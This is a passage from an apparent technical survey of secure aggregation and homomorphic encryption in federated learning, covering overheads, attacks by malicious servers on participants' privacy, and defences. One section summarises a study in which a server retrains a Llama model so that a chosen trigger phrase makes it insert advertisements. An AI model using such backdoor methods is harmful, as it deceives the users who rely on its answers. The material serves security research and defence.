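With full packing, n cancels out and the expansion is log₂ q / 8, so a designer has to shrink the modulus q to send less. The modulus needs room for the value, the errors and any smudging noise, plus about 40 bits in this setting for each successive multiplication. The default leaves room for two multiplications, which a server can use to weight the updates and divide by the total. If participants multiply their updates by their numbers of examples before encrypting, the server only has to add. A single 60-bit prime would then be enough, and the expansion would fall to 7.5.

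Saengtong and colleagues tested how small the primes can be. A scale of 18 bits ruined the models. At 22 bits, many lost more than a percentage point of accuracy, and on two of the three datasets accuracy began to fall again during longer training. At 26 bits and above, the encrypted models matched the unencrypted ones. The recommended setting uses a fresh modulus of 54 bits, which gives an expansion of 6.75. For a model with 6.6 million weights, each participant sent and received 257 to 468 megabytes per round across the settings tested, compared with about 53 megabytes without encryption.

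### Two reports that seem to disagree

Böhm and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise brain tumours in scans, some of them with simulated quantum circuits. Encryption increased the size of a model with about 2,000 parameters from 9 KiB to more than 250 MiB, and they concluded that the overhead was too high for most real applications. Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026) reported in *FedHENet* that CKKS increased their payload only 2.25-fold and added less than 5% to the running time.

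In the first study, one model with 2,052 parameters took up 256.76 MiB and another with 4,145 took up 518.65 MiB, or about 128 KiB per parameter in both cases. That is the size of a ciphertext with one prime left, stored in 64-bit words, so the software must have used a separate ciphertext for each parameter. Böhm and colleagues mention only that they encrypted each layer separately, without tuning the settings.

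Those figures describe what the server sent to each participant. The uploads were larger, at about 654 MiB per participant, because fresh ciphertexts still contain all three primes. With full packing, the 2,052 values would fit into one 280 KiB ciphertext.

Poor packing probably also explains why a larger network, with 12.9 million parameters, ran out of memory on a machine with 200 gigabytes. Its encrypted update would take up about 3.7 terabytes with one value per ciphertext, but 0.9 gigabytes if fully packed. The study is good evidence that careless packing makes encryption unusable, but weak evidence of how much overhead is unavoidable.

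FedHENet trains much less, only the final layer. Each participant runs its images through a fixed, pre-trained network and computes statistics from which the server can derive the best final layer in a single round. Participants encrypt only one of these statistics, a matrix with roughly 5,000 entries for ten classes. Dopico-Castro and colleagues don't state their CKKS parameters or how they packed values into ciphertexts, but they must have packed many into each one. Ten participants transferred 331 megabytes in total, while one ciphertext per value would take about 1.5 gigabytes per participant at the default setting.

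Even perfect packing would give a ratio of 2.25 only with a modulus of 18 bits, or 36 if the unprotected numbers take up 64 bits each, and both are smaller than any modulus Saengtong and colleagues tested. The ratio most likely describes the whole message, including the large matrices that participants send unencrypted. From these, the server can work out how strongly each pair of image features occurs together in a participant's data. Dopico-Castro and colleagues treat only the encrypted matrix as sensitive and don't test what the others reveal.

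### Extra time depends on the training

The two reports differ less in running times than in sizes. For the models that Böhm and colleagues trained with the same number of participants with and without encryption, encryption added 4% to 17% to the running time. All parties ran on one machine, so these figures don't include the time to send the enormous messages over a real network. The server did most of the extra work. Averaging 20 updates took about a minute instead of a fraction of a second, and the server's memory use rose from less than 1 GiB to more than 50 GiB.

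A percentage like this depends heavily on how long the training itself takes. In tests by Saengtong and colleagues, encryption and decryption took 39 milliseconds of a 2.5-second round, or 1.6%, for a model with 30,000 weights. For the model with 6.6 million weights, they took 7.5 seconds of a 9.2-second round, or 82%. Most of that time was spent on encryption, which took about 4 milliseconds per ciphertext, roughly seven times as long as decryption.

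Encryption also stops the server from testing the model. An unencrypted model trained by Böhm and colleagues scored 90% on the participants' own test data but only 53% on the server's. The encrypted version scored 91% on the participants' data, but the server could not test it, so nobody would have noticed a similar gap.

### Threshold keys and separate keys

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues measured two alternatives to the shared key used in these studies, threshold encryption with full smudging noise and their own protocol with separate keys. They used 32 participants, updates with 16,384,000 entries and a single processor thread. The times below include one participant's work and the server's, but not the one-time set-up.

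| Seconds | Threshold BFV | Threshold CKKS | Separate keys, BFV | Separate keys, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 6.5 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Adding 32 updates | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Joint decryption | 28.8 | 37.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Total | 37.7 | 53.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

Most of the difference comes from decryption, where the threshold schemes have to generate and add very large random numbers. CKKS is affected more because it also has to encode every value at a scale too large for a processor's normal arithmetic. The separate-key protocol can have a similar problem. With a 92-bit modulus, its CKKS version took 17 seconds instead of 6.

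At the ciphertext sizes given earlier, the encrypted update takes 492 megabytes with a threshold key and 86 with separate keys, compared with 66 for unprotected 32-bit numbers. Participants must also send their contributions to the decryption. With separate keys, these are as large as the encrypted update.

| Setting | Bits sent per value | Relative to a 32-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| Default CKKS, one value per ciphertext | 2,293,760 | 71,680 |
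| Default CKKS, full packing | 560 | 17.5 |
| CKKS as Saengtong and colleagues recommend | 216 | 6.75 |
| Threshold BFV, 20-bit values | 240 | 7.5 |
| Separate keys, BFV, 21-bit values | 42 | 1.3 |

The advantage of separate keys shrinks as precision rises, because the smudging noise then makes up a smaller share of the threshold modulus. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate that threshold ciphertexts are 13 to 16 times as large at 5 bits of precision and 3.3 times as large at 128 bits.

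### A medical trial

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 660,427 people in four Swedish counties to predict heart attacks and heart failure within four years. Two of the four sites ran on cloud machines operated by separate companies, connected over the public internet.

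Encryption caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The small neural network reached an AUC of 0.686 with CKKS and 0.680 without it, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between sites. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person.

In the study, training took 17.7 hours with encryption and 10.5 without, but most of this 69% increase must have come from something other than encryption, perhaps the shared cloud machines. Encrypting and decrypting an update took 0.02 seconds, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds. A version that added noise for differential privacy, without encryption, took 17.4 hours. For a simpler model, the encrypted run was the fastest of the three.

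Inefficient packing of parameters into ciphertexts also increases the traffic. An encrypted update for a network with only 66 parameters took up 5.4 megabytes, although all 66 would fit into one ciphertext of about 0.2 megabytes. Sharma and colleagues didn't tune the settings because a few megabytes caused them no difficulty.

### Encrypting only part of the update

Encrypting only the parameters that reveal the most reduces the overhead. Böhm and colleagues cite FedML-HE, a 2024 system by Jin and colleagues, which resisted gradient inversion when it encrypted the most sensitive 30% of parameters along with the first and last layers. With the default CKKS setting and full packing, encrypting 30% of an update would reduce the expansion factor from 17.5 to about 6.

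The server then sees the other 70%. No simulator could produce those values from the sum alone, so the formal guarantee no longer applies to them. The only remaining evidence for their privacy is that particular attacks failed. If someone later finds a better attack, the server can run it on every update it has stored.

Small adapters save more without exposing anything extra to the server. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pre-trained weight matrix unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, participants send 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million. Encrypting all of these values at the default setting produces 16 ciphertexts totalling 4.4 MiB, while the full matrix would take 64 MiB unencrypted.

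Adapters are hard to combine with encrypted addition because each update is the product of two thin matrices, and summing each matrix separately and then multiplying generally doesn't give the sum of the updates. Participants can solve this by fixing one matrix at a public starting value and training only the other, which also halves the message. The savings from adapters depend on starting from a good public model, and everyone who can decrypt the averaged adapter still learns whatever it reveals.

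### Training once and never decrypting the model

In HE-OFT, the October 2026 system by Kanpak and colleagues, each participant trains an adapter and a final classification layer on its own, without encryption. It keeps the adapter, encrypts the change to the final layer, and uploads that change once. The server combines these changes into a shared layer that nobody ever decrypts.

The upload is small because its size depends on the number of classes and the width of the final layer, not the depth of the model. It ranges from 12 MiB for 4 classes to 44 MiB for 100. Before that, each participant needs a one-time key set-up of 344 MiB. With ten participants, the slowest step in combining the layers takes 4.2 seconds. On five tasks, the shared classifier was right 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 20% to 48% for a participant training alone. Training on the pooled data would have reached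 89% to 99%.

The server learns how many examples each participant has but doesn't see the updates or the model. The participants don't see the model either, and receive only a predicted label for each query. If they received the scores for every class instead, 769 queries would be enough to calculate the model's whole final layer.

Hiding the scores moves the heavy computation from training to use. The server has to find the highest score without decrypting any of them, and each comparison takes a long chain of multiplications. These use up the modulus, which the server must then restore through a slow operation called bootstrapping. On one processor core, a query takes 443 seconds for 4 classes and 1,713 seconds for 100. Returning the scores instead would take 2.6 seconds for 4 classes. With 100 classes, a hospital would need about 20 days to classify a thousand notes on one core.

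All these times come from the configuration with too little smudging noise, described earlier, and adding enough would make the system slower.

### Training wholly under encryption

In ordinary encrypted aggregation, participants train on unencrypted data, and the server only adds the results. Training wholly under encryption also keeps the model encrypted while the parties compute gradients with it. Every layer then requires multiplications between encrypted numbers, and simple polynomials have to replace the usual activation functions.

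Kanpak and colleagues still use POSEIDON, a 2021 system by Sav and colleagues, as their reference point for training under encryption. With ten participants, it trained a small convolutional network in about an hour and a half (5,283 seconds). Kanpak and colleagues consider this approach impractical for the pre-trained language and image models they use, so their participants train without encryption. Adding 32 encrypted updates of 16 million entries takes 1.4 seconds in the separate-key protocol.

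### Billions of parameters and faster hardware

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues report that running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the update. If this holds for a billion parameters, their protocol would need about six minutes of computation on one core and an encrypted upload of 5.3 gigabytes per participant. Threshold BFV would need about 38 minutes and 30 gigabytes. These figures are extrapolated from a test with 16 million entries and exclude the time for the upload, which must be repeated every round.

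In the measured results for large models that Kanpak and colleagues cite, participants encrypt far less. In SHE-LoRA, they encrypt a selected part of an adapter and send the rest unencrypted. For Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each participant encrypted 0.125% of the parameters. This took 242 seconds and produced 386 megabytes of ciphertext per update. The system's main experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and all participants shared one key.

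HE-OFT should scale better because it encrypts only the final layer. Widening that layer from 768 to 4,096 features, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, increases the upload for 100 classes from 44 to 212 MiB. Kanpak and colleagues measured this increase but tested accuracy only on much smaller models.

GPUs have made complex computation on encrypted data faster. Kanpak and colleagues ran one bootstrapping operation in 2.3 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, compared with about 23 seconds on a CPU core. They project that this speedup would cut an HE-OFT query from 443 to 56 seconds for 4 classes and from 1,713 to 255 seconds for 100. They didn't run whole queries on the GPU, and they found no GPU library that supports bootstrapping with jointly generated keys.

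Encrypted addition benefits much less from faster chips. The server already adds millions of values in a second or two on one core, and a faster chip doesn't make the ciphertexts smaller. Participants can speed up their encryption, but a 30-gigabyte upload over a 100-megabit-per-second connection still takes 40 minutes.

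## A server that breaks the protocol

In masked aggregation, a malicious server can invent participants, give participants conflicting reports of who has dropped out, or fill a round with participants it controls. Each tactic is a way to collect enough shares and keys to unmask one participant's update. The server can also leave the masks in place and either expose an update by sending participants different models or announce a false result.

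### Invented participants

A phone in SecAgg learns who else is in its group only from the server. A malicious server can therefore expose one phone's update by inventing the other 999 members of the group. The server generates their keys, so it can compute every pairwise mask the phone uses. It also receives the 999 shares of the phone's self-mask seed meant for the other members, so it can remove that mask too and read the update. The phone can't distinguish this from an ordinary run with 1,000 participants. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because the server holds nearly all the shares.

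Bonawitz and colleagues require a public-key infrastructure, which prevents the server from replacing participants' keys with its own. Participants sign the fresh public keys that they send in the first round, and the others stop if a signature doesn't match the registry. The server then can't read or alter the shares it relays, because the participants encrypt them with keys that only they can derive. It can only fail to deliver them, so it can lie only about who has dropped out.

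The registry prevents the server from impersonating real participants, but the server can still register fake ones. How many it can register depends on how difficult and expensive registration is. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) argues that registering millions of false identities would be too expensive, citing Hong Kong Post's digital certificates, which require a personal identity document. That requirement would work for hospital staff, but few people would show an identity document to help train a keyboard's prediction model.

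Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest that the registry could be run by an outside organisation or a verifiable key directory such as CONIKS. The operator of such a directory publishes a short cryptographic summary of all its entries. Participants can check that their own entry is correct and that everyone has the same summary, so an operator who swaps a key risks getting caught. Participants still can't tell from the directory whether each entry belongs to a real person. Willow needs registered keys only for its committee, which had 100 members in the tests, so its registry is much easier to arrange than one covering every phone.

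If the server runs an ordinary registry itself, it can add 999 invented participants or hand out its own key in place of someone else's. Privacy then depends on the server's honesty during registration. Bonawitz and colleagues say their argument still works without a registry if the server honestly forwards the public keys at the start. Rajabi and Toorani make a similar assumption, even in the versions of their protocol for malicious servers. After an honest registration, their server must commit to the full list of keys with a short hash, so that it can't later show different keys to different hospitals. This protects the hospitals from an intruder who takes over the server after registration, but not from an operator who was dishonest from the start.

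### Contradictory stories about dropouts

A server can collect shares of both of a participant's secrets by telling some of the group that the participant finished and the rest that it dropped out. The server needs t shares of each secret, and colluding participants give it shares of both.

If n_C of the n participants collude, the server needs t − n_C honest participants in each part. There are n − n_C honest participants altogether, so the trick fails if 2(t − n_C) is greater than n − n_C. This simplifies to the condition in the theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues for malicious servers:

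2t > n + n_C

With n = 1,000 participants, n_C = 333 colluders and a threshold of t = 667, the condition 2t > n + n_C holds, since 1,334 > 1,333. The server would need 334 honest participants in each part, or 668 in total, but there are only 667. With one more colluder, it would need 333 in each part, and the 666 remaining honest participants would be just enough. The honest-but-curious version tolerates up to 666 colluders at the same threshold, so allowing for a server that may lie halves the number of colluders tolerated.

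The condition alone isn't sufficient. Even if the server can't get both secrets of any one person, it could use many different lists to recover the masking keys of more people than a single list would allow. Fewer updates would then remain in the sum. The malicious version of SecAgg therefore adds a consistency round before anyone releases a share:

1. The server sends each participant the list of those whose masked updates arrived. Each participant checks that the list has at least t names, signs it and returns the signature.
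2. The server collects at least t signatures and sends them to the participants who signed.
3. Each participant checks that at least t people signed exactly the list that it received. If so, it releases its shares. Otherwise it stops.

Two different lists can't both collect the t signatures needed to pass. Colluders can sign both lists, but each honest participant signs only one, so the same count as before applies. All honest participants who release shares therefore use the same list. It has at least t names, of which at most n_C are colluders, so the sum contains at least t − n_C honest updates. In the example, this is 667 − 333 = 334.

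For a group of 1,000, the threshold sets these limits:

| Threshold t | Most colluders allowed | Fewest honest updates in the sum, with that many colluders | Dropouts tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 | 500 | 499 |
| 667 | 333 | 334 | 333 |
| 800 | 599 | 201 | 200 |

With 1,000 phones, a threshold of 501 protects against a server acting alone but fails if two phones collude with it. A threshold of 800 protects against the server even if well over half of the phones collude with it, but the round fails if more than a fifth of the phones lose their connection.

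The signatures add little computation, but participants must stay online for a fifth round of messages. When participants share masks with only a few neighbours, the protocol needs a different check because no participant interacts with the whole group. In the version by Rajabi and Toorani, participants who send a masked update also sign a statement for each neighbour that they are included. A participant releases shares only after enough of its neighbours have acknowledged its inclusion.

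Another defence makes the server post the list of online participants on a public ledger, so that everyone sees the same list. İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025) object in *FedPoP* that anyone can then see who took part and follow a participant's activity over time. Hospitals in a publicly announced project might accept this, but phone users would have more reason to object.

### Filling the group with colluders

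All these limits concern the participants in one round, and the server normally chooses them. Jiang and colleagues consider a population of 100,000 devices, of which 99% are honest. A round often has only a few hundred participants, so the server could fill it almost entirely with colluders from the other 1,000 devices.

In Lotto, the devices select themselves. Each device uses its own secret key to apply a verifiable random function to the round number. The function produces a number that nobody can predict without the key, and a proof that this number is the only valid result for that key and round. To draw about 200 participants from 200,000 devices, a device might join if its number falls in the lowest 0.1% of the range. The other participants check every proof, so a colluder whose number is above the cutoff can't join.

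The server can still influence which devices take part. The number of devices drawn varies, so Lotto aims for about 30% more than it needs, and the server removes the surplus. A malicious server will remove only honest devices, which can raise the expected share of colluders by a factor of about 1.3. The server could also announce a population of 200 instead of 200,000, so that every device is selected. To prevent this, devices refuse to take part if the announced population is below an agreed minimum. They also sign the list of participants, much as in the consistency round.

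Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 devices collude. A server that chooses participants freely can always fill more than 5% of a 200-device round with colluders. Under Lotto, the probability of this is about 1.3 in ten million. Jiang and colleagues also calculate that the server's chance of exposing an update in SecAgg is below 9 in a million per round if the threshold t is above 53% of the group. That risk adds up over thousands of rounds, but a higher threshold makes it negligible. At t = 134, the server would need 68 colluders in a round, and it would get about 1.3 on average.

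Lotto lengthened training rounds by at most about 10% in tests with up to 700 devices, and added less than 1% to the traffic. It relies on the registry even more than SecAgg does, because the registry generates the secret keys for the draw. If devices generated their own keys, a colluder could try many and register one that wins often.

Random selection also conflicts with the common practice of speeding up training by preferring fast devices with useful data. Lotto lets the server exclude the worst candidates before the draw, but participants can't verify which ones are the worst. If 5% of the devices collude and the server may exclude 75% of the population, a malicious server can raise the colluders' share to 20% by excluding only honest devices. With an exclusion limit of 20%, training was about as fast as with the unprotected method, and excluding only honest devices would raise the colluders'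 share from 5% to only 6.25%.

*Dordis* (2022) proposes a simpler scheme in which the server draws the participants, using a hash of the current model as input to the random function, and sends the proof to everyone selected. It argues that the server can't easily shape the model to get the draw it wants. This seems optimistic if the server is malicious, because it could try many slightly different models and keep the most favourable draw.

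### Why the proof needs a random oracle

In the theorem for honest-but-curious servers, the simulator receives the record of dropouts at the start. A malicious server chooses which participants to treat as dropped out after receiving the masked updates, and can base that choice on them. The simulator for a malicious server must therefore generate the masked updates before the set of participants in the sum is fixed.

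The three inputs are again 5, 11 and 20, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. Suppose the simulator sends the invented messages 12, 45 and 77, which wrap around to a total of 34. If the server keeps all three participants, the result must be 36, so the masks it removes must add up to 98. If the server declares participant 3 missing, the first two messages add up to 57 and the result must be 16, so the masks must add up to 41. The simulator receives the server's choice only after sending the messages, and must then reveal seeds that produce the right masks.

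With one-entry updates, the simulator could search for suitable seeds. But a mask for a million entries is far longer than a 256-bit seed, so almost none of the possible masks can be generated from a seed. The simulator would then be unable to find suitable seeds, and the server could tell the invented record from a real one.

The random-oracle model removes this obstacle. It treats the function that expands the seeds as a black box that returns a random output for each new input, and everyone must query the box to learn an output. The simulator controls the box, so it can wait until it has the sum before choosing the output for a seed the attacker hasn't yet queried.

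Real software replaces the random oracle with a concrete hash function, which anyone can compute directly. The proof therefore rules out attacks that treat the function as a black box, but not attacks that exploit its inner workings. Cryptographers widely accept such proofs, but the proofs give less assurance than those without the idealisation and are awkward to combine with zero-knowledge checks on the hidden updates. Bonawitz and colleagues also need a stronger form of the Diffie-Hellman assumption, because a malicious party can choose its public keys to learn something from how honest participants respond.

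Willow's proof also uses a random oracle. Bell-Clark and colleagues show that their original definition of security cannot be met without one if participants can send messages at any time and the committee does less work than processing a full-length update would require. They also prove a version secure without the oracle, but under a more complicated definition.

### A gap in Willow's proof

A published proof that a protocol is secure against malicious parties can be faulty, as in the recent case of Willow, the one-message protocol described earlier.

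Willow's committee decrypts only the sum of the participants' keys. Suppose two honest participants have the keys 13 and 21. A colluder who sees their encrypted keys can't read them, but can combine them into an encryption of −34 because the encryption allows addition. The colluder submits this as its own key. If a third honest participant has the key 8, the sum of all four keys is 13 + 21 − 34 + 8 = 8. The committee decrypts this sum as usual, which gives the server the third participant's key and lets it read that participant's update. Bell-Clark and colleagues call this a correlated-ciphertext attack.

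Willow requires a proof of knowledge from each participant, which is meant to prevent this. The colluder doesn't know that its key is −34, so it shouldn't be able to produce the proof.

The usual definition of a proof of knowledge, however, considers a cheating prover who works alone. A colluder in Willow can see the valid proofs of many honest participants, and the definition doesn't rule out reworking these into a valid proof for a related ciphertext without knowing the key. The security argument has a similar problem. The simulator has to attach fake proofs to the honest participants' messages and then extract the colluders' keys from the colluders' own proofs, but the usual extraction guarantee no longer applies once the attacker has seen fake proofs.

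Hafezi and colleagues show that the proofs need a stronger property called simulation extractability, which means that even an attacker who has seen many fake proofs cannot produce a new valid one without knowing the secret. They prove that their proof system for WillowFold has this property. Three of Willow's five authors worked on the correction.

The gap is not an attack on Willow, because a proof system can have the stronger property even if the original argument didn't require it. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (2024) does describe an attack on another published protocol, MicroSecAgg, which reuses one set-up for many training rounds. Ottenhues and Koch broke LaPS, a patented lattice-based scheme from 2018. With enough ciphertexts, they could recover the participants' secret keys. They then searched related papers for the same faulty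 proof steps. A new protocol's proof is therefore stronger evidence of security after other researchers have had a few years to examine it.

### Checking the sum

The registry, the consistency round and random selection protect privacy, but they do not prevent the server from adding the updates correctly and then announcing a different total. Verifiable aggregation lets participants detect a false total.

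Rajabi and Toorani use an auxiliary notary to help participants check the server's sum. Before training, the notary publishes a random seed, which everyone expands into a random vector of the same length as an update. Each participant computes the dot product of its update and this vector and sends the result, called a tag, to the notary. The notary adds the tags of everyone on the server's list. Participants then compute the dot product of the server's announced sum and the same vector, and compare the result with the notary's total.

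For two-entry updates and the random vector (3, 8), the numbers might be:

| | Update | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | (5, 2) | 15 + 16 = 31 |
| Participant 2 | (11, 4) | 33 + 32 = 65 |
| Participant 3 | (20, 1) | 60 + 8 = 68 |
| Sum | (36, 7) | 164 |

If the server announces (36, 9), participants calculate 108 + 72 = 180 and reject it. But if it announces (44, 4), they get 132 + 32 = 164 and accept it. The server can find such a false sum because it has the random vector before it announces a sum. Rajabi and Toorani therefore describe their method as a lightweight consistency check and don't claim full protection against a malicious server. The check would be much stronger if the server had to commit to its sum before anyone drew the vector.

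The check also doesn't detect when the server leaves a participant out of both the list and the sum, because the notary gets the list from the server. It works only if the notary does not collude with the server. Each tag also gives the notary one equation about a participant's update, which reveals a very small amount about a vector with millions of entries.

A tag in this system takes up 61 bits however large the model is, so the check adds little communication. Participants still have to process every entry of their own update and of the announced sum.

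Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, attach cryptographic tags to the updates that the server can add up but can't forge. The combined tag lets participants verify the sum without exposing individual updates. The paper reports low computational overhead and includes tests on networks with millions of parameters. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) divides the work between two servers that check each other. Its tags have a fixed size, and participants send about as much data as they would without protection.

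### An altered final model

Correct aggregation doesn't guarantee that the server releases the model the participants trained. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that aggregates correctly in every round, then retrains the finished model before releasing it. The retrained model answers most questions normally but inserts an advertisement, such as one for a particular clinic, when a question contains a chosen phrase.

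To do this without spoiling the ordinary answers, the server needs text that resembles the participants' data. The researchers approximated such text from the updates participants had uploaded. The source of the text mattered considerably in tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on medical questions, in which a second language model graded the ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

| Text used to retrain the model | Advertisement appears | Grade of ordinary answers |
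|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 7.69 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| Reconstructed from participants' updates | 95% | 7.41 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

When participants trained all of this model's weights, the attack using reconstructed text succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases across the datasets. For a Qwen model of similar size, it succeeded in 75% to 100%. Reconstructing text from 5% to 20% of the updates was enough.

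The server in these experiments saw each participant's update separately. Secure aggregation would remove that source of information, making it harder for the server to hide an alteration well. It would not stop a server that had obtained similar text elsewhere, such as one run by a hospital group's technology supplier with its own medical records.

Verifiable aggregation helps only if participants also check the released model against the verified sums. A hospital that has the previous model and a verified sum can compute the next model itself and compare it with the server's version. If the server retrained the model after the last round, the two would differ. A phone that took part in one round can't do this for the whole training run, and a customer who receives only the finished model has nothing to compare it with.

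If the participants signed the model, such a customer could check their signature. In FedPoP, participants jointly sign the global model, although the purpose is to let them prove later that they helped train it. The whole system, including signing, added 0.97 seconds per round in a prototype. But İşler and colleagues designed FedPoP for an honest-but-curious server, so its security analysis doesn't cover a server that tries to get a false model signed.

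## A server that chooses what participants train on

The checks described so far begin after participants have computed their updates, but the server also sends out the model they compute them from. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can use this to read one participant's update, even when the secure aggregation protocol works perfectly. The server needs no colluders, invented participants or false reports of dropouts.

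### The argument

1. Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns nothing about the honest inputs beyond their sum. The proofs take these inputs as given. An attacker may choose the colluders' inputs but has no control over anyone else's.
2. In federated learning, a participant's input is its update, which depends on the model it received as well as on its data.
3. The server sends the model, and participants can't see what the others received.
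4. A malicious server can therefore influence the honest inputs, and can choose models that make the sum reveal one participant's contribution.

None of these steps depends on how the protocol computes the sum, so Pasquini and colleagues replaced the protocol with its ideal functionality, the trusted party that only adds. Suppose three participants would normally send updates of 5, 11 and 20. If the server gives the first two a model that produces an update of 0 on any data, the trusted party correctly reports a sum of 20, which is the third participant's update. Sultan, Bo and colleagues point out in *RLSA-PFL* (2025) that homomorphic encryption doesn't help, because it also protects updates only after participants have computed them.

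### Making the other updates vanish

Pasquini and colleagues use the term model inconsistency for a server sending different versions of the model to different participants in the same round. In their first attack, gradient suppression, the target receives the ordinary model and everyone else receives one that can't learn. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative input, and a unit stuck at zero receives no gradient. Units sometimes get stuck by accident during training, but a malicious server can cause this throughout the model. Taking several local steps doesn't prevent the attack, because a model with no gradient stays the same after every step.

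The server obtains the target's update almost exactly, however many people take part, but it can expose only one participant per round. Pasquini and colleagues then used gradient inversion to reconstruct handwritten digits and small photographs from these updates. Inversion faces the same difficulties as it would without secure aggregation, such as large batches and models that resist it.

The target sees nothing unusual, but everyone else computes an update of zeros, which practically never happens in honest training. If their software withheld such updates, too few participants would remain to reach the threshold, and the server would get no sum.

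The second attack, the canary gradient, is harder to notice. The server uses it to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the target trained on a particular photograph. It prepares the target's model so that two of more than 250,000 parameters receive a gradient only if the photograph is in the batch. It prepares the other participants' models so that those two parameters never receive a gradient. The rest of each update looks normal.

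In tests on an image classifier, the attack always detected the target photograph when it was in the batch. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case, with batches of up to 512. Half of the tested batches contained the photograph, so 99% accuracy means a false alarm for about 2% of the batches without it. If a server tested 1,000 participants and only one had the photograph, it would correctly identify that participant but also get about 20 false alarms. The attack is therefore better for checking whether a suspected participant has a photograph than for finding which of many participants has it.

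### One altered model for everyone

A server can also extract data while sending everyone the same model. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) add a layer that sorts training examples into narrow ranges by a simple measurement, such as image brightness. If only one example falls into a range, the server can calculate that example exactly from the gradient, using the kind of division described earlier for fully connected layers. The server needs a rough idea of how the measurement varies across participants' data.

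With 128 ranges, the attack recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. A smaller version, which adds about 1% to the model's parameters, is designed to recover a single example and succeeds about one time in four. It recovered one photograph from an average over 16,384 photographs. Secure aggregation still hides whose example it is, but the example itself may identify its owner. The recovered photograph, for instance, showed a minibus with a legible licence plate.

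This attack works poorly when many participants each take several local steps. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that it recovered less than 1% of images with 30 participants. LOKI's own attack also adds layers, but gives each participant different parameters, so that the participants' gradients end up in separate parts of the sum. In one round with 100 participants, it recovered 5,290 of 6,400 small images and identified which participant each came from. If the server sends everyone the same model instead, LOKI recovers slightly fewer images and can't attribute them.

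For those 100 participants, the layers LOKI adds contain about 80 million parameters, or about 157 million if everyone receives the same model. Typical models for phones have only 4 to 8 million in total, according to figures collected by Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*.

In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) describe an attack in which the server changes the model's parameters but not its architecture, so that the gradient of a chosen kind of example dominates. Zhao and colleagues note that this attack recovers at most one image per round, after several rounds of preparation.

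| Attack | What the server sends | What it learns | What participants could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient suppression | a model that can't learn, to all but the target | the target's update | updates of zeros, except at the target |
| Canary gradient | slightly different models | whether the target used a chosen record | very little |
| Fowl and colleagues | one model with an added layer | some examples, but not whose | an unexpected layer |
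| LOKI | added layers, usually with different parameters for each participant | most examples and their owners | unexpected layers and a much larger model |
| Wen and colleagues | one model with altered parameters | single examples | abnormal parameter values |

### Inspecting the model

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that no such attack can be both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic training. They point out that standard machine-learning software rejects or ignores added layers when it loads new weights into an existing model. This stops attacks that need an added layer, but only if the participant's app has its own definition of the architecture. Fowl and colleagues consider services that let outside organisations train their own models on people's phones, where the organisation can't change the app's code but chooses the architecture.

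Wang and Li also built a detector that trains the received model for five steps on 128 examples and looks for abnormal shifts in its parameters. This took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The detector's warning score rose to nearly 100 billion under the attack by Wen and colleagues, compared with less than 4,000 in honest training.

Some attacks avoid such obvious traces by training the manipulation into the model. Wang and Li argue that the best of these, SEER, depends on batch normalisation, which many newer networks have dropped, and that several local training steps overwrite the manipulation. Further local training doesn't undo gradient suppression, because there is no gradient to overwrite anything. The target of that attack also receives an unmanipulated model, so it would find nothing by inspecting it.

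An attacker who knows the test can also adapt to it. Zhu and colleagues studied servers that alter the finished model and found that the alteration changed the weights two to three times as much as an ordinary round. Checking the size of the change can catch this, but not a server that keeps the change small.

### Making sure everyone has the same model

Model inconsistency is easier to rule out than manipulation in general, because participants only need to compare what they received. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each participant sign a hash of the model it received and that the server forward the signatures to the other participants. With 1,000 participants and 256-bit signatures, each would receive 32 kilobytes of signatures. Participants need registered keys to sign, which SecAgg already requires against a malicious server.

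Their other proposal requires no extra messages. Each pair of participants in SecAgg computes its mask from both the shared seed and the model each received, so the mask cancels only if they received the same model.

Suppose the server attacks participant 3, so that the inputs are 0, 0 and 20. Participants 1 and 2 have the same model, so they still agree on their mask, 37. For the masks they share with participant 3, participant 1 computes 64 and participant 2 computes 81, but participant 3 computes 15 and 42 because it has a different model.

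| Participant | Input | Masks | Message, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | + 37 + 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | − 37 + 81 | 44 |
| 3 | 20 | − 15 − 42 | 63 |

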